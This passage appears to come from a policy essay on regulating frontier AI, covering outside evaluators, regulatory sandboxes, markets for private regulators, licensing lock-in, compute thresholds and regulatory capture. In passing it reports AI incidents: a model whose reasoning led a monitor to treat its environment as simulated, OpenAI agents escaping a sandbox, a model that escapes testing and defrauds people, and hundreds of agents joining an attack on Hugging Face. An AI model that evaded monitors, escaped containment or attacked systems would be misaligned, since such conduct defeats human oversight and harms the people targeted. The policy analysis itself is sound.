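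But METR is there by invitation, and a company with more to hide might not invite evaluators. Amodei's proposed law would remove that choice. Even then, evaluators will have to rely partly on automated monitors, since no team can read 481 million transcripts. One of the new monitors that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers for years may also come to share their assumptions.

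Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can bring in knowledge that developers lack. An institute could test whether a model helps with a classified method of attack and tell the developer the result without describing the method. But the developer may struggle to fix a flaw that the institute is not allowed to explain. Institutes also need access, time and expert staff, and the US institute's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of spring 2026. Government testing also carries risk, since the British institute reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5.

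### Sandboxes, expiry dates and state laws

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on a limited number of customers, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. (It differs from a software sandbox, the isolated computer from which OpenAI's agents escaped.) The regulator learns how the product behaves, while the company finds out what the regulator will want. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the EU's AI Act provides for AI sandboxes in every member country.

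A regulatory sandbox would suit an AI tool that helps a hospital schedule operations, because a few months with a few hospitals would reveal most of the common mistakes. A trial that small would almost certainly reveal nothing about a rare disaster. The sandbox also limits harm only if the product can't leave it. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies in the British sandbox went on to raise about 15 percent more capital, but that is evidence about investors' confidence, not safety.

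An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a rule after some experience with it. That could help with AI, where a good safeguard may be out of date within months. But legislators can renew a law without learning anything. The 2004 postponement of passenger-safety rules for spaceflight was supposed to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 2028. Expiry dates work better if the law also specifies who will collect the evidence and what Congress should find out before voting.

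Different state laws can also serve as experiments. Justice Louis Brandeis made the best-known version of this argument in a 1932 Supreme Court dissent, where he wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory" for the rest of the country. He was defending Oklahoma's licensing requirement for making and selling ice, which the majority struck down.

States make poor laboratories for frontier AI regulation. Their laws are too similar, and a developer that sells the same model everywhere will often follow the strictest rule in every state, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. States can still learn from each other about procedure. If incident reports filed under New York's shorter deadline turn out to be hasty and useless, while those filed under California's longer deadline are good, other legislatures can copy California's deadline.

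Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin turned this kind of learning into a general theory of "experimentalist governance," drawn largely from the European Union, in *Learning from Difference* (2008). It works as a cycle:

1. Central and local bodies agree on broad goals and on ways to measure progress.
2. Local bodies, which may be national regulators or companies, pursue the goals as they see fit.
3. In return they report their results and take part in reviews that compare them with others using different methods.
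4. Everyone revises the goals, the measures and the procedures in light of what the reviews found.

Sabel and Zeitlin designed the theory for situations in which nobody knows in advance exactly what the goal should be or how to reach it, which describes AI safety well. It uses local knowledge, as Hayek wanted, but also requires participants to explain their results to others. It works badly where results are hard to compare. If five developers protect their models in five ways and none has a catastrophe, reviewers learn little about which way is best. Competitors also have commercial reasons to withhold what they know. Sabel and Zeitlin would counter this reluctance by threatening to impose a rule that uncooperative participants would like even less, and a strict license could serve as that threat.

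### A market for regulators

If competition is a good way to discover products, it may also be a good way to discover methods of regulation. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a system based on this idea. They argue that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and that leaving the task to industry lets private companies make value choices that belong to the public.

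Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the required result, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete on cost and quality, and Hadfield and Clark expect them to invent new tools, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems are performing. They think the government is unlikely to build such tools itself.

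If private regulators inspect AI companies, the government doesn't have to know how to do it, but it must still know whether the inspections work. For harms like fraud or car accidents, it can count how many occur. It has no such count for loss of control of an AI system, so it would have to judge the private regulator's reasoning, much as a licensing agency would judge a developer's.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version of the idea. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own standards. A developer that met one body's standards and passed its yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behavior, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's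 example of the second exclusion is a model that escapes during testing and defrauds people, so the plan would have left OpenAI exposed to lawsuits over an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Ball prefers private bodies partly because they can pay experts more and adopt new technology faster. He also worries about who would influence a single federal agency. AI companies might, but so might lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose professions AI threatens, and they could ask for rules that make AI less useful. He would regulate the whole company instead of each model, since models change constantly and some are never released. The incidents of 2026 support this approach.

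To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's license, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. But officials might never use this penalty, because if most frontier developers had chosen the same body, revoking its license would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. The protection itself is also questionable, given Rogers's finding that medical devices became safer when their makers lost a similar defense.

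The idea has advanced quickly in Congress but has not yet become federal law. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, named the private bodies "independent verification organizations." In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a very similar plan in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, as Ball noted in *What Should Be Done*. By December, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act also relied on such organizations, though the MONITOR Act requires approval, which makes it much stricter than Ball's original voluntary plan. Illinois's upcoming audit requirement is the closest equivalent in state law.

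### How to pay a private regulator

Bova and colleagues modeled how private regulators would behave under different kinds of pay set by a government. Each regulator decides whether to be careful, which costs more but lets it detect unsafe behavior, or careless. AI companies see this choice, then race to build a valuable new system. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator is careful. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster, and a regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it down.

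Bova and colleagues compare two ways to pay. Under a "bounty," the regulator earns money only when it catches an unsafe company. Under "vigilant" pay, it always earns the money unless it misses an unsafe company that it should have caught. In their main example the payment is 1.2, being careful costs 1, and a careful regulator detects an unsafe company 60 percent of the time while a careless one never does. The regulator's profit is then:

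| What the companies do | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant pay, careful | Vigilant pay, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, a careless regulator always earns more than a careful one. Raising the bounty would help only briefly, because companies would behave well once they saw a careful regulator, leaving nobody to catch. Vigilant pay rewards a regulator's care only in the bottom row, where that care makes companies safe when they otherwise would not be. In simulations where regulators and companies copied whoever was doing best, vigilant pay produced many careful regulators and safer companies, though some regulators still grew complacent.

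Such a market can help only within a certain range of risk. Let r be the chance that an unsafe company causes a disaster, and s how many times faster it works than a safe one. If the prize is large enough to make the cost of safety work negligible, society does better with safe companies when s(1 − r) is below 1, but competing companies settle on safety by themselves only when it is below 1/3. A private regulator can help when the value is between 1/3 and 1. If skipping safety makes work 1.5 times as fast, the useful range of r is from about 33 to 78 percent. If it makes work four times as fast, the range starts at 75 percent, and at lower risks the market would mostly hold back projects worth having.

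Those percentages look implausibly high because, in the basic model, a disaster harms only the company that causes it. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders equal to 20 percent of the benefit of getting the technology early, regulatory markets became much more worthwhile. When the harm to outsiders was large enough, overregulation was no longer an important concern. The argument for regulatory markets, like the argument for other safety rules, therefore rests mostly on harm to people outside the industry.

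Bova and colleagues also found that a government regulating directly, with the same ability to detect unsafe behavior, would prevent more of it but overregulate far more. This result comes largely from the model's assumption that private regulators stop investing where care does no good, while the government always keeps up its effort. A real agency that reviewed its own rules might do better.

A more serious difficulty is that the government must discover which unsafe companies the private regulators missed. If it discovers only a share d of them, a careless regulator keeps its pay whenever a miss goes undiscovered, and being careful is worthwhile only if the payment is greater than 1/d. A payment just above 1 is enough if the government finds every miss, but the payment must exceed 4 if it finds only a quarter of them. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need to monitor AI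 companies independently, so a regulatory market reduces what officials must know, but they would still need to know a good deal.

### Auditors who go soft

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason not to examine it closely. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies were in much the same position as private AI regulators would be. American authorities recognized certain agencies, financial rules relied on their ratings, and the banks that created mortgage securities chose which agency to pay. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities given that rating that year, 83 percent were later downgraded.

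Ignorance was also to blame, because the agencies badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But older evidence suggests that who pays for a rating can itself affect it. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did during those years, and that the gap closed once Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too.

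Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a company's own staff check its products. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who know the aircraft better than any official. During development, Boeing increased the power of the flight-control software that was later involved in two crashes. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of that software until after the first crash. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of responding Boeing employees who did this certification work said they had perceived potential undue pressure from management. They had the right knowledge, but their employer wanted the aircraft approved. In 2020 Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more control over who does the work.

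Independent verification organizations would at least be separate from the developers they audit. Ball suggests making their staff sell shares in AI developers, limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off their boards. These rules are sensible, but an auditor whose staff own no shares in a developer could still lose that developer as a client if it gives a failing assessment.

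Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make a large difference. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of their measurements. False reports that a factory met the standard fell by 80 percent, and the factories polluted less. Anthropic's proposals for random assignment and a common fund follow the same logic. Repeating measurements would be harder in audits for loss-of-control risk, since a second auditor would have no better instrument than the first.

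## Does approval freeze current techniques?

Critics of licensing argue that a government agency writes its standards around the safety methods it already knows, so developers keep using those methods after someone invents better ones. Economists call this lock-in. Even an independent, honest auditor can have the same limitation of recognizing only familiar methods.

### How old methods gain an advantage

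Suppose an agency licenses models that can write attacks on hospital computers, and in its first year every applicant relies on a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The agency's standard therefore explains how to test a filter. Then a developer finds a way to remove the dangerous skill during training, so its model needs no filter. The standard doesn't forbid this, but the developer has to persuade the agency that tests meant for filters don't apply, or wait for a new standard. If the new method is worth $5 million more than the old one and the extra delay costs $8 million, the developer will keep the filter.

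Agencies can take a long time to update their rules. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity wrote that American rulemaking had accumulated so many extra procedures, analyses and reviews that agencies were reluctant to revise existing rules, a problem lawyers call ossification. Dickinson, who draws on McGarity, fears that early AI laws will lock in early designs and push inventors toward fields with fewer rules. Agencies often issue informal guidance instead, which is quicker to change, but McGarity warned that relying on it could make them less accountable.

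Approval can delay every new product and raise its cost, whatever method it uses. It freezes current techniques only if it burdens new methods more than old ones. Much of the evidence critics cite shows only a general slowdown.

### Drugs after 1962

The economist Sam Peltzman produced the best-known estimate of how much innovation an approval system prevents. He studied the 1962 drug law, which required proof that a drug works, gave the FDA control over tests on people, and ended its 60-day deadline for rejecting a drug. In 1973 he used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict from the demand for prescriptions and doctors' services how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. They introduced far fewer. The number of drugs with a new active compound fell from about 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 a year in 1963–1970, and Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline.

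The FDA first answered that the missing drugs were unimportant. But the expert ratings Peltzman collected suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. The FDA's own review of older products found a much larger share ineffective, but it included many mixtures of existing ingredients, while Peltzman's figure covered only new compounds.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) that Peltzman attributed to the law everything his model failed to predict. Chemists may already have found the easy drugs, better toxicology had made testing more expensive, and thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing."

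To separate these causes, Grabowski and his coauthors compared the United States with Britain, which began reviewing drugs for safety in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. They counted the new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research, and set the 1966–1970 figure for each country at 100:

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
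| 1960–1961 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–1966 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–1970 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–1974 | 74 | 42 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. After Britain tightened its own rules in 1971, its productivity fell more steeply than America's. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that regulation multiplied the average cost of a new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total increase. They deliberately attributed all of Britain's decline before 1971 to other causes, so the true effect may be larger. But the British data begin only two years before the American law, which is a short baseline.

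The 1962 law therefore very probably made new drugs scarcer, but it is much less clear that the law froze techniques, because a clinical trial measures what happens to patients regardless of how the drug works. In December 2020 the FDA authorized two vaccines made with messenger RNA, a technology that no approved vaccine had used before. The first authorization came three weeks after the application. The makers had to show that their vaccine was safe enough and that vaccinated people caught COVID-19 less often, but not that it resembled older vaccines. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent reassessment of these trade-offs, finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. That is a good argument for faster review, but the vaccines still had to pass large trials.

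### The first device of its kind

Medical devices provide more direct evidence about novelty. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined American approvals of high-risk devices from 1977 to 2007. The first device in a new FDA product category spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer under review than the second. By contrast, earlier research on drugs had found that the first product of a kind was approved about a week faster than the second.

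Stern attributes much of the delay to uncertainty about what an application should contain and how the FDA would judge it. Unfamiliar technology does not seem to be the cause. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in the 1980s. From 1997 it put some redesigned defibrillators into new product categories, and the first device in each category still waited longer, although the FDA had understood the technology for years.

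In 2002, companies began applying to sell drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open. The FDA did not publish its criteria for them until 2008, after it had received five applications and approved four. Stern studied nine kinds of device for which the FDA published criteria and found that later approvals took 6.1 months less, a reduction of about 40 percent. Some of that improvement may have come from the FDA's experience reviewing several earlier devices of each kind. But the result is encouraging because publishing criteria is inexpensive. It also suggests that informal guidance can be very useful to inventors, despite McGarity's worries about accountability.

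Published criteria might also create some lock-in. The FDA bases them on devices it has already seen, so they may speed up approval of similar devices but do little for a different solution to the same medical problem. Stern did not measure this, but *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the published version of the study, reports that small firms are less likely to be first in a new device market, which fits the idea that being first is expensive.

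Approval can also help new techniques, because doctors may avoid a device that nobody has tested properly. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares American devices with those in the European Union, where companies had to do less testing before sale. It estimates that without the information from required tests, risk would shut down the market, and that Europe could gain 20 percent in economic benefit from more testing. These estimates depend on an economic model. They are compatible with Rogers's finding that patents rose when the FDA eased approval, because Rogers studied established types of device, whose quality doctors could already judge.

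### Reactors and the search for a neutral rule

Nuclear power is a common example of lock-in. Every commercial reactor now operating in the United States is a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant. The main licensing rules, Part 50, date from 1956, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC 2026) acknowledges that they suit light-water technology. A company with another design had to ask for exemptions from requirements that did not fit that design.

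This dominance had causes other than licensing. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces it largely to the US Navy, which developed light-water reactors for submarines. These reactors had a large head start when a civilian market appeared. By the time other designs were ready, light water was hard to displace, even though many experts considered it inferior. Lock-in can also happen without regulation. The leading language models of the early 2020s all used the transformer design, which no agency had required.

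A law that took effect in January 2019 required the NRC to write rules that would suit any kind of reactor. The staff's draft of September 2022 ran to 1,252 pages. *NRC Staff Whiffs On Nuclear Licensing Modernization*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, argues that the staff removed the technical details of light-water reactors but still demanded many of the same design features. For example, a developer would have to provide several barriers against a release of radiation even if its reactor was too small to release a dangerous amount. In an industry survey about an earlier draft, 85 percent of companies developing advanced reactors said they would rather use the old rules.

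Members of Congress from both parties also objected. Their letter, published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2023), listed six problems the commissioners still had to resolve, including how strictly to limit radiation and which unlikely accidents a design must withstand. The commissioners ordered changes in 2024, though Utility Dive reports that many in the industry still found the revised version too prescriptive. The final rule, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, more than seven years after the law. Companies can still apply under the old rules instead, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

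The episode shows that deleting a technique's name from a rule does not make the rule neutral. Regulators also have to decide what result they want from every design, which the NRC's staff found hard even with decades of experience.

The NRC could still approve other designs under the old rules, however. On March 4, 2026, three weeks before it announced Part 53, the NRC approved construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor* confirms that TerraPower applied under Part 50. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* dates the application to March 2024, so the permit took about two years. TerraPower also needs a license to operate the plant.

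TerraPower's reactor was the first commercial design other than light water to win approval in more than 40 years. Licensing is only part of the reason for that gap, since American utilities ordered hardly any new reactors of any kind for decades. TerraPower had unusual support, including money from Bill Gates (Fortune, 2026) and a federal program to demonstrate new reactors. A small company without such backing might have given up.

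### Standards that no existing technique could meet

Regulation can also push companies toward new techniques. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90 percent by 1975, and to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Nobody then had a way to meet these limits. Economists call such standards technology-forcing. The carmakers had voluntarily installed a simple control device in California in 1961 but had shown little interest in developing others.

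The law set emission limits but let carmakers choose how to meet them, and within five years American companies were selling cars with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust chemically. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, studied emission-control patents from 1970 to 1998 and interviewed experts. They conclude that the standards led to more invention and made American companies more innovative relative to foreign rivals. A carmaker also needs an EPA certificate before it can sell a new model, so the new techniques arrived under a system of prior approval.

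Patents measure invention rather than cleaner air, and nobody can observe how the same industry would have developed without the standards. But carmakers probably would not have installed converters on their own, because the buyer paid for the device and everyone else got most of the benefit.

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, point out that technology-forcing regulators must understand what an industry can achieve, or they may force it to develop something too expensive or ineffective. Carmakers' deadlines slipped to 1980 for the full hydrocarbon limit and 1981 for the carbon monoxide limit, and Congress weakened the nitrogen oxides limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, describes how the EPA assessed technologies and held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to suspend the standards for a year.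 An AI agency could learn in the same way, though it would also hear from companies that have an incentive to call a safeguard impossible.

The approach worked less well for car safety. In 1970 regulators ordered carmakers to provide automatic crash protection, such as airbags, for front-seat passengers by July 1973. Regulators and carmakers then changed course repeatedly and fell short of what Congress had wanted. One explanation is that the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, while the EPA had much less freedom to postpone its deadlines. Companies are unlikely to invest heavily in a new technique if they expect regulators to postpone the deadline.

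Standards that name a technique have a different effect. Before 1990, American law required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from smoke. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001) finds that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run, but finds little evidence that they made scrubbers remove more pollution. Invention continued under the law, but companies had a reason to cut the cost of complying and hardly any reason to do better than the law required.

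### The proposals of 2023, three years later

Altman, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, and Anderljung and colleagues proposed AI licensing in 2023, long enough ago to compare their proposals with what has happened since.

| Part of the 2023 proposals | How well it suited the AI of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duty to assess risks | Well, because it names no technique |
| Outside testers | Well, though they need access to a company's internal models and records as well as its products |
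| Incident reports | Well, if they include near misses |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Fairly well, but models increasingly recognize tests |
| Approval at release | Poorly, because unreleased models can also cause harm |
| A threshold for training computing power | Poorly, because models can gain ability in other ways |

The broad duties covered techniques that hardly existed in 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Developers can now scan this reasoning for signs of misbehavior, as OpenAI does with automated monitoring. A duty to reduce risk covers this safeguard, but a list of the best safeguards of 2023 would have left it out.

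However, the proposals may look better than a working license would have, because they left the details to an agency that Congress never created. That agency would have had to write tests, probably for chatbots that answered one question at a time, and might then have struggled to replace those tests when companies began selling agents that work for hours.

The threshold for computing power has become the most outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports on models above 10²⁶. California legislators used the same figure in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and in the law he signed in 2025.

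Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why a training-compute threshold no longer works well. Models like o1 perform better when they use more compute while answering, which the threshold doesn't count. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ operations, yet it beat many frontier models at coding. Within months, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. A threshold for single models also doesn't measure what many small models can do together, which matters more now that some 700 agents have taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

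More efficient training also causes problems for fixed computing thresholds. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the European threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper computing lets more companies train models above a fixed threshold, including many models far behind the frontier.

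It is also hard to decide which computing to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing it used to generate artificial training data, repeat a failed run, or test a technique that did not help. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to cover a successor that needs far less computing because a covered model discovered a more efficient design. If they settle these questions, a developer close to the threshold can then arrange its training to stay below it.

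Lawmakers foresaw that the thresholds would become outdated. The European Commission can change the EU threshold, and can apply the same duties to a dangerous model that falls below it. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, although only the legislature can adopt them. These provisions make the rules less rigid, but changing a threshold won't help much if a model's ability comes from something other than training.

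### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies. Their illustrative threshold is $1 billion spent on research and development of broadly capable AI in the past year, or planned for this year. They compare AI to banking. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Likewise, a safe AI agent can become risky overnight if its developer stops monitoring it.

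Companies also change more slowly than their models. A covered developer could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it found in the models it was training, storing or using. Officials would not have to decide when an update creates a "new" model, and the law would cover models the company never intended to release. It could also cover dangers outside the models themselves, such as an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems or a spy who steals its methods.

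The proposal addresses whom to regulate but doesn't settle what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention requirements ranging from public disclosure to the kind of licensing and constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

A developer might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. Splitting up the spending would also be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

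Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with small developers. If the ability to design biological weapons spreads to cheap models, many dangerous developers will spend far less than $1 billion. They say they "do not have any very good answer" for this case. They favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and worry that controls on who may have or use a model would threaten personal liberty.

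Spending is also only a rough sign of danger. A spending threshold would miss a company that builds a dangerous model for $200 million but cover a wasteful company with a harmless one. More efficient training weakens a spending threshold as well as a computing threshold, though the leading companies are likely to remain above either one. California already combines the two approaches, applying its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

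Regulating the company avoids one source of lock-in, a fixed legal description of a dangerous model. But it does not help an official judge an unfamiliar safeguard.

### How far the evidence applies to software

A delay uses up more of a developer's lead in AI than in medical devices. Stern estimates that 7.2 months is 16 to 21 percent of the time the first device of its kind has the market to itself, which implies a total of about three to four years. A frontier model may lead its rivals for only six months. A 7.2-month delay would use up that entire lead, and a 60-day wait would use up a third of it. If all leading developers had to wait equally long, they might keep their relative positions, but they would all lose ground to developers the law did not reach.

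Governments can partly compensate drug companies for slow approval by extending their patents. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, describes an economic model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13 percent. An AI developer would gain little from a longer patent on a model it expects to replace within a year.

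A drug keeps the same formula for years, while a developer may change an AI model every few weeks, sometimes to repair a safety flaw. If every change needed approval, a known flaw could stay in use while the developer waited. The FDA has a partial solution for medical software. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without applying again. This works well for routine improvements but not for techniques nobody had thought of when the company wrote the plan.

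Other differences suggest that approval would hold back new techniques less in AI than it did in drugs or nuclear power. Testers can often measure a dangerous ability in days or weeks, whereas a drug trial may take years, so demanding evidence should raise costs by a smaller proportion than it did for drugs after 1962. AI developers also have less invested in old methods than the owner of a reactor that must run for decades. Formal rulemaking is the greater worry, because an AI rule that took as long as Part 53 and named particular safeguards would probably be out of date before it took effect.

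The risk of freezing techniques also depends on which danger a safeguard addresses. For hacking, a developer with an unfamiliar safeguard can let outside experts attack the model and show the agency how often they succeed, just as the vaccine makers could point to their trials. No comparable test exists for loss of control, so reviewers are likely to judge a new safeguard by how closely it resembles those they have already accepted. For example, they may come to expect every developer to scan its models' written reasoning. A developer whose next model does not reason in words would then have to win approval for a different safeguard, and might find it very hard to prove that it works better.

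## Does licensing protect the leading firms?

A license that delays every AI developer would hurt some more than others. Critics suspect that it would barely burden the leading companies and would protect them from competitors. One reason is that compliance costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's budget. Another is that an agency that knows too little about AI may have to learn from the leading developers, whose practices can then become the legal standard for everyone. Exempting small companies would address the cost, but the agency would still depend on what the leaders tell it.

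### A bill that doesn't shrink with the company

In a hypothetical case, a developer has to spend $20 million a year on tests, auditors and lawyers to keep its license. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argued in the week of Altman's 2023 testimony that a company with billions of dollars in support could easily recommend licensing, because the compliance costs would discourage newcomers.

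The effect of this cost depends on what the newcomer is trying to do. In "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs was growing 2.4 times per year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A $20 million license adds 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run, and a company that can raise $1 billion can probably raise another $20 million. But for a startup that adapts an existing model for $2 million, the license would raise the total to $22 million. The fixed cost is therefore a serious barrier mainly if the law also covers work well below the frontier.

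Waiting for approval costs money too. A startup that spends $5 million a month would spend another $20 million during a four-month review, while an established developer could keep selling its previous model. Rogers's study of medical devices suggests that such barriers matter, since many more new companies entered the market after the FDA eased approval. The study doesn't separate the effect of fees and paperwork from the effect of delay.

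### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, restricts how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue. It doesn't require a license to launch an app, but it imposed new compliance costs on large and small companies at the same time, and economists have studied the results.

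*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It reports that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the arrival of new ones fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as steeply. This matters for the discovery claim because, if nobody can tell beforehand which apps people will want, a cost that discourages weak apps will also discourage some good ones.

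Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) blame Google for much of the disappearance. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it was removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Google's store lost about half a million apps by the end of April 2018, weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters. Kollnig and Binns accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but they don't think the data can separate its effect from Google's.

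Their criticism badly weakens the claim that the law removed a third of all apps. It does less damage to the finding about new apps, because a purge of outdated apps and clones should not have kept so many popular new ones from being released. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are better evidence of the law's effects, though the survey missed developers who had gone out of business.

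Neither result shows that large companies gained. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, looked for such gains directly. Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. Throughout 2018, Johnson and colleagues repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites, appearing as a user in France, and recorded each site's vendors. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent.

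In this case the websites chose which vendors to keep, and they may have kept the big ones because their products were better or because they seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. A hospital could likewise choose a leading AI developer to avoid blame, even if a smaller one had an equally good license.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels overall. Only advertising vendors, which regulators had criticized most, remained about 6 percent more concentrated. But regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors because they stopped worrying about fines. Johnson and colleagues also lacked a clean comparison group, and vendor use had been growing for years. A license might have a more lasting effect, because a developer cannot sell anything until it has one.

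### When the regulator learns from the companies

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually acquired by an industry for its own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture, though Stigler never used the phrase. He thought established companies would rather have the government keep out competitors than give them money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share. His example was the American limit on oil imports. It cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although he thought refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash.

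Voters allow this because each loses only a little and has no good reason to study oil quotas, while the companies have a great deal at stake. Stigler's theory therefore depends on the ignorance of voters, and a regulator who understood the industry perfectly could still serve the companies.

Dickinson connects Stigler's theory with Hayek's. An agency that knows it lacks expertise will ask experts, who mostly work for the leading companies. Those companies can then describe their own methods as best practice, knowing that competitors with different designs or less money will struggle to copy them. This can happen without bribery, and the officials may sincerely believe the advice is neutral.

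Suppose an agency is writing a standard for models that can attack hospital computers, and it consults the three largest developers. All three run their models on their own servers and employ big teams to vet customers, so the agency requires every developer to have a vetting team. That might make sense for the three companies it consulted, but a small competitor whose model can't carry out such attacks would have to hire a team it doesn't need.

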